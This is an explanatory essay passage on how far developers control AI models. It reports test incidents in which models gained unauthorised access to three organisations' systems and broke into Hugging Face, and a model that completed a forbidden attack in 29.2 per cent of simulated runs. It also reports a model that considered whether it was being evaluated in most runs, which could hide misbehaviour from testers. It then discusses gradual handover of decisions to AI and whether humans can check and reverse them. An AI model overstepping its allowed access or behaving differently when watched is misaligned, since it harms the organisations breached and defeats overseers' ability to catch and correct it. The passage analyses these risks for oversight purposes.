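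Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had internet access during the tests because of a misunderstanding with a partner, although the instructions said they would not. They had not tried to escape, and one stopped when it realised it was on the real internet.

These cases are evidence that developers do not fully control their models, but not that control is impossible. People found out what had happened and could investigate it. Clearer instructions also helped. In the UK institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed a forbidden attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, but the behaviour became much less common when researchers stated that anything not on a list was off limits. It is more worrying that Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look,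 because developers cannot correct problems they have not noticed.

A developer can also test a model and decide not to release it. This works only if the tests catch the problem, and they may miss it if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. In one test before release, the UK institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs. Cancelling a release also does not prevent accidents during testing, which is when the models broke into Hugging Face.

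People could also keep the ability to control AI and choose not to use it. Letting an AI complete a task, such as translating a letter, is clearly different from letting it run a country, but many decisions fall in between. An AI that ranks a hospital's patients by urgency is completing a task. If AI also sets the budgets, hires the doctors and decides which hospitals to close, it is governing the health service, although nobody voted to let it. Kaczynski and Joy had feared this kind of gradual handover.

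A more useful test is whether people can check and reverse a decision. A hospital that uses AI to rank patients can have doctors review a sample of the rankings, compare what happened to the patients, and go back to the old system if the results are worse. That works only while the hospital still employs doctors who can rank patients themselves.
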